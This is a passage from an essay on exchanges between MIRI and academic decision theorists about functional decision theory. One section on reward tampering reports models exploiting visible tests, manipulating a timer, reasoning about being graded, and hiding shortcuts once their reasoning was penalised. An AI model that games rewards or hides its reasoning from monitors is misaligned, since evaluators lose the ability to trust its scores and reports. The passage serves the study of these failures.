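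These guarantees rest on stated assumptions. Most of the designs require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's acts. If others can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate, a point for which the authors cite MIRI work by LaVictoire and colleagues. This defence against tampering can therefore fail for programs that read each other's source code, the subject of LaVictoire's 2015 talk.

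### Fooling the reward function

In another version of the grid, the reward function receives a view of only the four squares above and to the right of the agent, and counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can stick fake diamonds on this view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four squares with fakes and then walk to the goal. This doesn't change the reward function's settings, so the designs above don't help.

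One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the designer could reward only that sequence. Everitt and colleagues admit this is of little use, because a designer who knew the sequence could simply program it.

The more promising remedy comes from Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes rather than on what its camera shows. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens still has to predict what it will see when the picture comes off, so it has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. The reward is based on that belief, so the picture does not increase it. But the reward function must correctly interpret how the agent stores its beliefs. If one version of the agent writes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9,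 0.1) and a later version writes it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage opposite behaviour. The agent could exploit this by changing how it represents the world, so the designers must again make it plan as if its current representation would last.

Combining the remedies produces an agent with no reason to tamper at either point, provided the assumptions hold. This protection doesn't weaken as the agent gets cleverer. But it applies only to agents that pursue exactly the objective their designers wrote down, and training may not produce such agents. It also doesn't prevent gaming, since a reward function can be badly designed even if the agent never tampers with it.

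Everitt's 2018 talk in Munich, "Goal Alignment in Reinforcement Learning", probably covered an early version of this work, since the paper's footnotes list the names Everitt had used for three of its main ideas in a work from the same year. The authors thank Armstrong and Ortega, who had both spoken at the Cambridge meetings.

### Gaming and tampering in current models

In 2019 the authors thought that most learning agents were not capable of serious tampering, but that has changed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has caught leading models exploiting tests they could see, reusing stored answers and manipulating the timer that measured their performance, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. Exploiting visible tests is gaming in Everitt's sense, while manipulating the timer is closer to tampering because it corrupts the information that the score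 depends on. The survey warns against combining such different behaviours into a single rate.

Training by reward seems to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models on identical tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the evaluation 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from V3 by further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison is good because the models share so much, but it covers only one pair, and the further training also made R1-Zero more capable in general.

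The grid of rocks and diamonds belongs to a set of test environments called AI Safety Gridworlds, which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts into text for language models. Without any training on the tasks, leading models scored well on the reward they could see but failed at the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning did not correct this in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models were competent enough from the start to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one. In a test of whether an agent would let people interrupt it, models did well by accident, because they had misunderstood the environment.

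Current models also reason about who is scoring them, which makes them more like Oesterheld's agent than any model available in 2019. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without writing that reasoning out. This became more common during training and was less common in ordinary use.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in training at Google that is relevant to Hibbard's remedy. Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what a model wrote while reasoning, as well as to its actions. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety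 monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

Hibbard wanted the reward to depend on the agent's beliefs because beliefs are harder to fake than observations. A language model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a readable record of its beliefs, but in Google's case, penalizing that record made it less accurate. Everitt and colleagues' version would read the internal states that the agent uses to predict the world. The agent could not falsify those states without also making its predictions worse. Nobody has yet shown how to read them reliably in a model of this size.

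## Did the philosophers change their views?

The strongest sign that the meetings influenced a philosopher would be a published position that differs before and after them. Acknowledgements, citations and new research questions are weaker signs, because philosophers also thank people who disagreed with them, cite theories to criticize them, and take up subjects because funding is available. Even a real change of mind may have another cause. Wolfgang Spohn, who spoke at the Munich workshop in 2018, had already argued in a 2012 paper that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If he had published that paper in 2019, it would have looked like a result of the workshops.

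The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers' views give a rough baseline. In 2009, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and 21% towards taking one. The rest chose neither, many because they didn't know the problem well enough. In 2020 the figures were 39% and 31%. Among those who picked a side, the share of one-boxers rose from about 40% to 44%.

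The change is small, and some of it may reflect who answered, since the 2020 survey covered a wider group of philosophers. Most respondents don't work on decision theory. Among the 31 specialists in the 2009 survey, 61% took both boxes and 26% took one. The answers also don't show whether people take one box because of evidential decision theory (EDT) or functional decision theory (FDT), and they don't identify causal decision theorists who would take both boxes themselves but build a machine that takes one. The figures would look much the same whether MIRI had persuaded nobody or a few dozen people.

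### Easwaran's classification

The clearest case of influence is Kenny Easwaran, who was at Texas A&M University at the time of the Cambridge conference. He developed the idea for his *Synthese* paper at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in September 2013. He presented it at Newnham in May 2015 and twice more in Texas that year, and the paper came out in the special issue in 2021.

Easwaran classifies Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that makes the agent's act go together with the state of the world. Three familiar problems show why both are needed:

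| Problem | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst | Why act and state go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, million there | One box, million there | Two boxes, no million | One box, no million | A predictor studied the agent |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Defect, copy cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperate, copy defects | Both run the same program |
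| Smoking lesion | Smoke, no lesion | Abstain, no lesion | Smoke, lesion | Abstain, lesion | The lesion makes people want to smoke |

In each row, one act is better whatever the state, but people who choose it tend to be in the worse state. Anyone who wants to take one box and also smoke has to appeal to the last column. Egan's button belongs in a different class because pressing it is better for Paul if he isn't a psychopath and worse if he is.

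Easwaran classifies decision theories by where they intervene in the causal structure. A causalist intervenes on the act, but one can also intervene further back, on the plan that led to the act, or the habit that led to the plan. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Easwaran counts among the Newcomb-type problems, the best choice depends on where we intervene. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and the payment depends only on your intention, not on whether you drink. Suppose that being ill is as bad as losing $1,000. If we intervene on your plan, and you are someone who carries out plans, then planning to drink leaves you $999,000 better off. If we intervene on what you do in the afternoon, drinking leaves you $1,000 worse off.

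Easwaran thinks that more than one of these interventions can matter to what is rational, and that they can conflict, whereas most decision theorists would pick just one. He called this a "tragedy of rationality" on Julia Galef's podcast *Rationally Speaking* in August 2015. In a 2017 Reddit Q&A, *I'm Kenny Easwaran, philosopher working on formal epistemology, decision theory*, he explained that he thinks of rationality partly as being effective at achieving one's aims. People's personalities, habits, plans and individual acts can each be more or less effective, and in some situations the most effective habits lead to ineffective acts. He compared this to the dispute between utilitarians who evaluate rules and those who evaluate acts, and admitted that he did not yet have a fully worked out argument.

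Easwaran said that causalists try to avoid the tragedy by locating rationality at the last possible moment, when the agent takes or leaves the second box. Functional decision theorists, he said, locate it at the earliest, in a "fictional self-creation moment" when the agent chooses which algorithm to be. He thought both were worth evaluating, along with points in between, such as the period when someone is being educated. For several years he had been talking to people who held FDT and related views. In his *Synthese* paper he also mentions MIRI's problem of supposing that a fixed algorithm gives a different output.

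So Easwaran got a research question from MIRI but came up with his own answer. MIRI's researchers, like most causalists, wanted a single theory. His idea dates from 2013, before he presented it at the Cambridge conference and published it through the workshop series. He also kept following MIRI's work on another subject. In the 2017 session, someone asked him about his interest in social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another. He mentioned his own papers on mathematical proof and linked to MIRI's paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, as an interesting newer approach.

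MIRI's side did not welcome the idea of a tragedy. Rob Bensinger argued in an online discussion that philosophers who feel "trapped by rationality" could escape if they saw what was wrong with the reasoning that trapped them. *Coherent Care*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection to treating theories that evaluate policies as compatible with theories that evaluate single decisions. On its account, an agent is essentially a collection of decisions held together by a continuing purpose, so it is a mistake to treat a decision problem as an isolated point. This seems right about what makes something an agent. But the person in the toxin puzzle wants the same thing at midnight and in the afternoon, to be richer and not ill, and the conflict still arises.

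### Price, Ahmed, Joyce and Hájek

Huw Price's largest change of view came before he met MIRI's researchers in Cambridge. In 1986 he was arguing against causal decision theory, and by 2011 he was trying to reconcile it with evidential decision theory by changing the account of causation. In his 2011 paper, Price drew a parallel with chance. Suppose a coin is fair, but you have evidence that it will land heads, perhaps from a prophet with an excellent record. You can bet according to the chance or according to all your evidence, much as you can follow causes or evidence in Newcomb's problem. He thought such cases supported a modestly subjective view of both chance and causation.

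After 2015 Price changed his position on a narrow point. He and Yang Liu still defended the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, but they conceded that it fails for some possible agents. Hájek's objections probably prompted the concession, since their papers were a reply to him. MIRI's researchers had asked a different question, and Price never adopted their view that an agent chooses the output of an algorithm. He did spend his time differently, on a seminar on decision theory and "friendly AI", a research centre and a series of workshops. That change had begun before the conference, when he co-founded CSER.

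Arif Ahmed defended EDT before the conference and has defended it since. His 2014 book didn't discuss updateless theories, the family to which FDT belongs. The bibliography of *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection he edited for Cambridge University Press in 2018, lists four MIRI texts: Yudkowsky's 2010 report on an earlier theory, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the manuscript on FDT, and a companion paper called "Cheating Death in Damascus". This is good evidence that MIRI's theory had reached the academic literature, but weak evidence about Ahmed's own views, because the bibliography covers every contributor's chapter and Preston Greene's discusses FDT. It also lists Ahmed's 2017 manuscript "Exploiting Causal Decision Theory", so he was still arguing against that theory.

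In 2021 Ahmed was defending EDT against David Lewis's charge that it makes people behave like ostriches, avoiding bad news instead of bad events. According to *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023), he pointed out that the charge has several meanings. He preferred to reserve it for theories that would tell you to manipulate your beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fantastic, which EDT does not do. Ahmed also received a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund. The Center works on AI safety and has an interest in non-causal decision theories. But he had for years held the view that interested such organisations, so they may have come to him because of it.

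James Joyce published a review essay on Ahmed's book in 2016, then a chapter in Ahmed's collection defending CDT against some of the book's objections. In both he was responding to Ahmed, a fellow philosopher, and he remained a causalist. The clearest link between Joyce and MIRI is that MIRI's researchers drew on his earlier work. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce proved a representation theorem showing, roughly, that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that this theorem could easily be adapted to FDT.

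Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, doubted it. He explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that Joyce's theorem requires an agent who supposes she does something to be certain, under that supposition, that she does it. In FDT she supposes instead that the theory recommends doing it. If she supposes that FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, she may conclude that nobody would blackmail her, in which case she never refuses anyone.

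Alan Hájek's position had not changed when he published his Newnham argument about deliberation and prediction in 2016. By 2019 he was helping to organise the Canberra workshop, which shows that his interest in AI had grown but not that he had changed his view of deliberation.

### Schwarz's referee report

Few academic decision theorists came to accept FDT. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves said in a podcast interview that FDT and its relatives were much less clear than CDT and EDT, because nobody had written them up as precisely. She wasn't sure whether they were a real competitor or intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

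Schwarz had the same worry, but he also thought that FDT gives the wrong answers. He recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz then published parts of his report to explain why the theory had gained little acceptance among philosophers.

Schwarz's main example is a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT she should refuse if the blackmailer is good enough at predicting who will pay, because people who would refuse are then very unlikely to be threatened. The accuracy required depends on the stakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges a fraction e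 of people, someone disposed to refuse expects to lose $1,000,000 × e, while someone disposed to pay expects to lose $1 × (1 − e). Refusing is the better policy only if e is below about one in a million. This makes FDT less reckless than it first sounds, but the woman in the example has already been threatened, so the low odds of a threat no longer help her.

Schwarz conceded that this was a weak objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He was more interested in the claim that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT. If we compare people who are already facing the blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better, because they lose only $1. If we count how often people receive threats, followers of FDT may do better. But then the result depends on who else is around, since someone might offer good options to followers of CDT and terrible ones to followers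 of FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to exclude such examples by comparing theories only in dilemmas where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, but another of Schwarz's examples is harder to exclude. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 50 to him, a life with children 20, and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Under FDT, having no children is worth 50 × (1 − q) and having children is worth 20, so he should have them whenever q is above 0.6. Under CDT he should not, because he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A defender of FDT could reply that if his father had followed CDT, the man might never have existed. That is true,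 but it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable for that reason.

Schwarz thought a simpler way to build agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their copies was to change what they want. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A clone who cares about the other's sentence as much as her own compares the totals. Staying silent gives a total of 2 years instead of 10 if the other is silent, and 10 either way if the other confesses, so silence is never worse. A proud agent who would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay. Both agents can follow CDT. This is close to Briggs's point about redescribing problems, except that Schwarz uses it as advice for an engineer. His agent would still take both boxes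 in Newcomb's problem, but he thought such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

The referee also raised a technical objection. To use FDT, an agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they are prepared to derive anything from it. On that approach, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. Even if there is a way to avoid this, an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem needs to know whether she may assume that its answers to all other problems stay the same. If she may not, she could end up choosing an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

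MIRI's researchers knew about this difficulty but treated it as an open problem for a promising theory. Schwarz thought it left too little theory to assess. He also asked why they needed an impossible supposition, when an agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is possible even if it is false. He found no reason in the paper for rejecting this alternative.

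### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, published the most widely discussed criticism in 2019, after Carl Shulman suggested that he work out why academics disagreed with the rationalist community, a loose group centred on LessWrong in which MIRI's ideas about decision theory had developed. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody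 will ever predict her choices again.

Under CDT and EDT she pays $100 and lives. Under FDT she works out what would follow from each output of her algorithm, including its output in the simulation. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as her life:

Left: D ÷ 10²⁴

Right: $100

These are expected losses, so FDT favours the left box unless D is more than $10²⁶, and she takes it even though she can see the bomb. FDT violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible theory must satisfy. Under this principle, someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one.

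The best reply uses the same arithmetic. If a trillion trillion people are disposed to take the left box, about one of them will burn and the others will each save $100 without seeing a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how its followers do across the whole dilemma, including situations they probably won't end up in, and by that measure the left-takers do better. MacAskill evaluates the act of a woman who has read the note. Both calculations are correct. The left-takers' policy doesn't seem foolish in advance, since people take larger risks for $100 every day, but its advantages give the woman in front of the bomb nothing she wants. Anyone who holds FDT as a standard for acts has to accept that she should take the left box even though she will burn.

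MacAskill's other objections are to what FDT recommends. A predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's algorithm. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, she could predict by nationality. Suppose this makes her right 60% of the time, and the agent knows only her accuracy. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000. Under FDT, as MacAskill reads it, the correlation is merely statistical, so the agent takes both boxes. Most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would rarely give the one-boxing answer that was supposed to make it attractive.

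The objection is weaker if the agent knows how the predictor works. A woman who knows that she is Scottish, and that the predictor looks only at nationality, learns nothing about the box from her choice, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who argues for FDT because one-boxers get rich. MacAskill reports that Abram Demski of MIRI suggested accepting two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that this gives up much of the motivation for FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

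There is also no sharp line between a predictor and a mere correlation. MacAskill imagines a physical process that affects both people's choices and the contents of the box, then makes it gradually more complicated until it counts as a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must make FDT switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one.

MacAskill then asks what it means for two things to run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows "–4" for 2 + 2 and leaves out the minus sign when the answer is negative. If people there use the minus sign as we do, the calculator is computing something different from ours. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator is doing the same sum in a different notation. He thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which it is doing. If he is right, nothing determines whether a predictor ran the agent's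 algorithm, or therefore what she should do under FDT.

This objection matters a great deal for a predictor with a rough model of a person, or for two AI systems that different companies trained separately. It matters less for two copies of a program on identical computers, because hardly anyone would dispute that they run the same algorithm. MacAskill said the best response would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, and MIRI did not have one.

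MIRI's staff mostly answered in online discussions. Buck Shlegeris, who worked there, said he understood both critiques but found them unpersuasive, and thought the critics had missed some of the motivation for FDT. He guessed that academics were less interested in which theory would have good results if built into an agent. He also thought Schwarz's complaints about neglected literature were probably "completely legitimate". Bensinger, who wanted one theory for people and machines, pointed out that if someone invented a way to copy human minds tomorrow, causalists could end up playing the prisoner's dilemma against their own copies, and their theory would leave them worse off. He regretted that MIRI had not put more effort into a scholarly exchange, and blamed this on competing priorities and MIRI not being very good at talking to philosophers.

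### Journals and forums since 2019

Philosophers have made some use of FDT without accepting it. Isaacs and Levinstein use it in the journal *Philosophers' Imprint* to argue against EDT. Lewis had based his charge that EDT is ostrich-like on Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that one-boxing can't be ostrich-like in itself, because an agent who follows FDT can take one box without caring what news her act brings. So they look for a case in which only EDT goes wrong.

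In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John sees red now, doesn't know which round it is, and is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

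If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he might have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence of torture. If he weights each red flash he might be seeing by its probability, his confidence falls to about 87%. Under EDT he should therefore pay the dollar, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture. Under both CDT and FDT he should keep his money, since neither his act nor the output of his decision procedure influences the coin.

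The argument depends on a disputed view about what John learns. Some philosophers think "I see red now" tells him only that he sees red at least once. In that case he should be about 84% confident of torture whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar under EDT too. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge the problem. Their paper is less independent of MIRI than it looks, because Levinstein had already written a paper with Soares. Still, it treats FDT as one of the standard theories, which few journal papers did before 2015.

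*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) also takes FDT seriously as an alternative but sides with CDT. It describes how Newcomb's problem could plausibly occur in the real world, and builds up to that case through a series of easier problems. One is a version of the smoking lesion in which the lesion affects which decision rule a person uses. Another is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Anyone who disagrees with CDT about the final problem has to explain where in the series the disagreement begins. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and the paper concludes that if this question is a problem for CDT, it is equally a problem for FDT in the realistic case. This applies MacAskill's objection about the predictor's method to a case that someone could actually set up.

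On the forums, the dispute has become partly about how many academic decision theorists accept FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog joked that you could count them on one hand with most of its fingers missing. In a reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, someone who is "just barely" a published decision theorist asks to be added to the count. The writer accepts that FDT may be poorly defined, but proposes better-defined variants that would achieve what FDT was meant to.

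Bentham's Bulldog also insisted that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A reader called this "tendentious" and accused him of winning the argument by definition. The complaint has some merit, because Greene and other philosophers had defended a success-based view of rationality long before the argument reached the forums. But Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which invited philosophers to judge it by the usual standard.

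*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as stuck, with each refusing to give up a deeply held intuition, and suggests reading theories like FDT as accounts of commitment. This would make FDT easier for philosophers to accept, since causalists already agree that committing before a predictor examines you can be beneficial. It would also remove much of what made FDT distinctive, because an FDT agent acts as if she had made the commitment even when she never had the chance.

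## Did MIRI and other safety researchers change their views?

MIRI changed how it presented its decision theory after 2015 much more than it changed the theory. Functional decision theory (FDT) combines two ideas. An agent should choose as if it controls the output of its algorithm, and it should choose a policy covering every situation instead of reacting to the one it is in. Both ideas had appeared online by 2010, and MIRI's researchers had combined them by December 2014, five months before the conference at Newnham College.

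### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, wanted to explain why someone might take one box in Newcomb's problem but ignore a similar correlation in a medical case. In his example, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives slight protection:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
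|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing is better in both rows, just as taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box holds. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain the difference between the two problems. Yudkowsky answered by imagining someone who can make unbreakable resolutions. Even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would resolve to take one box if she could do so before the predictor studied her, since that would get the box filled. She would never resolve to give up gum, because that wouldn't change whether she had the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same argument in 2017, with smoking in place of gum.

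Timeless decision theory already had the agent choose the output of a computation, but the agent still updated on everything it saw. As a result, it refuses to pay in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but an agent that has seen tails and updated on it expects to gain nothing by paying.

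Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already proposed a theory that avoids this, when Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI with source code S that has to choose an output Y, given a string X of all its memories and sensory data. On Dai's "updateless" theory, the AI gives the output it would have committed to before making any observations, so it pays the $100.

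When MIRI released *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* in December 2014, its abstract included both ideas, under the names "strategy selection" and "logical counterfactuals". The July 2015 version, two months after the conference, replaced "strategy" with "policy". Soares and Fallenstein explain in that version why an agent needs both policy selection and logical counterfactuals. A version of CDT that chooses policies would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer, but it would still pay the one who already has the trading program's code. An agent that follows CDT might spend $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse, because it expects to save $50 million by paying the blackmailer.

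The updateless theory also had an embarrassing weakness, which Slepnev had described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is an updateless program that can simulate her perfectly. She has heard that it is a very good predictor, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, its best response, so the better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9.

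The July 2015 version cites five papers by Ahmed and two by Price, but these citations are weak evidence of the conference's effect, because the two groups were already planning it together when MIRI (2014) announced it ten months in advance. Soares and Fallenstein listed Price's work among attempts to repair evidential decision theory (EDT) that had been "largely unsuccessful to date", and cited Ahmed among the critics.

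### Why CDT never settles in Damascus

MIRI did find a philosopher to write with. Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford, attended a decision theory workshop in Berkeley in August 2015, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*. Preston Greene had attended a similar one in June, a month after speaking at Newnham. By May 2017 Levinstein and Soares had a joint paper to present at a philosophy conference in Seattle, and they later prepared a version for the *Journal of Philosophy*.

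*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) adapts its main example from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or spend $1 to travel to Aleppo. Death will kill you if you end up in the city he has picked. Otherwise you live, which is worth $1,000 to you. Death picked his city yesterday by predicting yours, and his predictions are perfect.

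Under CDT, your choice cannot move Death, so you should go by how likely he is to be in each city. But he has predicted you, so this depends on how likely you think you are to stay. If p is your credence that you will stay, the options are worth:

Stay: $1,000 × (1 − p)

Flee: $1,000 × p − $1

Whichever city you are about to choose, the other one looks better. Suppose you start 90% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so you lean towards fleeing. As you do, you become more confident that Death is in Aleppo. By the time you are 90% confident that you will flee, staying is worth $900 and fleeing only $99.

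If you revise your credences gradually, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation, they settle at p = 0.5005. Both options are then worth $499.50, so you have no reason to prefer one. Joyce thinks you may choose either. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks CDT determines what you should believe at this point but not what you should do.

Soares and Levinstein object that the $499.50 is an illusion, because you know that you will die wherever you go. Under FDT, you reason that if your algorithm outputs "stay", Death will be in Damascus and you will get $0, and if it outputs "flee", he will be in Aleppo and you will get −$1. So you stay and save the dollar, whereas a follower of CDT sometimes pays it to flee and dies in Aleppo anyway.

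### Ahmed's coin

A wasted dollar is a weak objection to a theory, but Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) had described a far more serious mistake, and Soares and Levinstein borrowed its example. In this version, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell you a coin for $1. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. If you buy it and toss it to choose your city, you have a 50% chance of survival, but if you don't buy it, you are certain to die.

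A follower of CDT refuses to buy the coin. She calculates that buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p), and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p. Whatever p is, either staying or fleeing is worth at least $500. By the same calculation, she would refuse at any price above zero, even though the coin would raise her chance of survival from zero to one half.

Ahmed defended EDT, which recommends buying the coin. Soares and Levinstein accepted his case against CDT but not his alternative. They thought EDT was right about the coin for the wrong reason, since it counts every correlation between an act and an outcome, including spurious ones. They illustrated this by adapting the blackmail puzzle from the 2015 report, in which EDT recommends paying because payment is evidence that there is no scandal. In their version, the target is a homeowner who may have termites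 instead of a program that trades shares, and the demand is $1,000 instead of $100 million.

They admitted that Ahmed's coin might not refute every version of CDT, so they added a case that would. In Death on Olympus, you can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you:

| You go to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
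|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is the worst of your three options whether Death is in Aleppo, in Damascus or on Olympus, so no standard version of CDT permits going there. But Death will be wherever you go, so you will get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. FDT and EDT therefore both recommend going to Olympus.

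Soares and Levinstein were looking for cases that would be "uncontroversially fatal" to CDT, because they accepted that Newcomb's problem divides people too evenly to settle anything. Olympus seems a poor choice, since it is much like Newcomb's problem. Someone who climbs gives up a sure gain, given where Death already is, and does better than the people who take it. A causalist who accepts being poorer than one-boxers can probably accept this too. The coin should trouble her more, because she cannot say that either city is better than buying the coin wherever Death is. Staying is better than buying it if Death is in Aleppo but worse if he is in Damascus, and the reverse is true of fleeing.

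### Joyce's lesion and the missing theory

They also responded to a case that Joyce discussed in 2012. You have a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because he would take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also causes their hands to shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

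If you go by the lesion's frequency in the population, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the average result of shooting is about −17. Under CDT, your credence that you have the lesion settles at 25%, where shooting is worth 0.

FDT has a different difficulty here, because the lesion is supposed to influence what people choose, but a lesion cannot change the output of a fixed mathematical function. Soares and Levinstein therefore suggest one way to complete the story, in which the lesion sometimes bypasses a person's reasoning and directly affects whether she shoots. Whenever her reasoning is in control, her choice is not evidence of whether she has the lesion, so she should shoot according to FDT, for an average gain of 2.

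They concede that people who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Joyce says something similar about two-boxers. The cases differ because adopting another decision theory before the prediction would have filled the box, but would never have removed a lesion. Still, the reply means that FDT's defenders can't just count who ends up better off, and must also say which parts of a person's outcome depend on her algorithm.

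FDT can give opposite answers about Egan's button depending on how someone draws the graph. The *Journal of Philosophy* version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats being a psychopath as a matter of how one would choose. Paul's algorithm then determines whether he is a psychopath, so he doesn't press. But a footnote allows for modelling the button like the lesion, with psychopathy bypassing Paul's reasoning. On that model, with killing all psychopaths worth 10 and his own death −100, he should presumably press if he is less than 10% confident that he is a psychopath.

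Both versions of the paper acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count. Soares and Fallenstein had reported both gaps in 2014. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced *Functional Decision Theory*, mentions that mathematicians routinely reason about what would follow if a conjecture were true or false, although one of the two is impossible. This is a good reason to think such reasoning is feasible, but it doesn't provide a theory of how to do it.

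### What MIRI changed for its new readers

Philosophers did influence what MIRI left out. *Functional Decision Theory* was much longer before "various rounds of feedback from the philosophical community", according to MIRI, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* grew out of the material that was cut. MIRI also cut a discussion of agents that search for proofs, and dropped some further Damascus cases for being "needlessly cruel to CDT". Slepnev had spoken about proof-searching agents at Newnham, so philosophers who read only the 2017 papers would have missed some of what MIRI had presented there.

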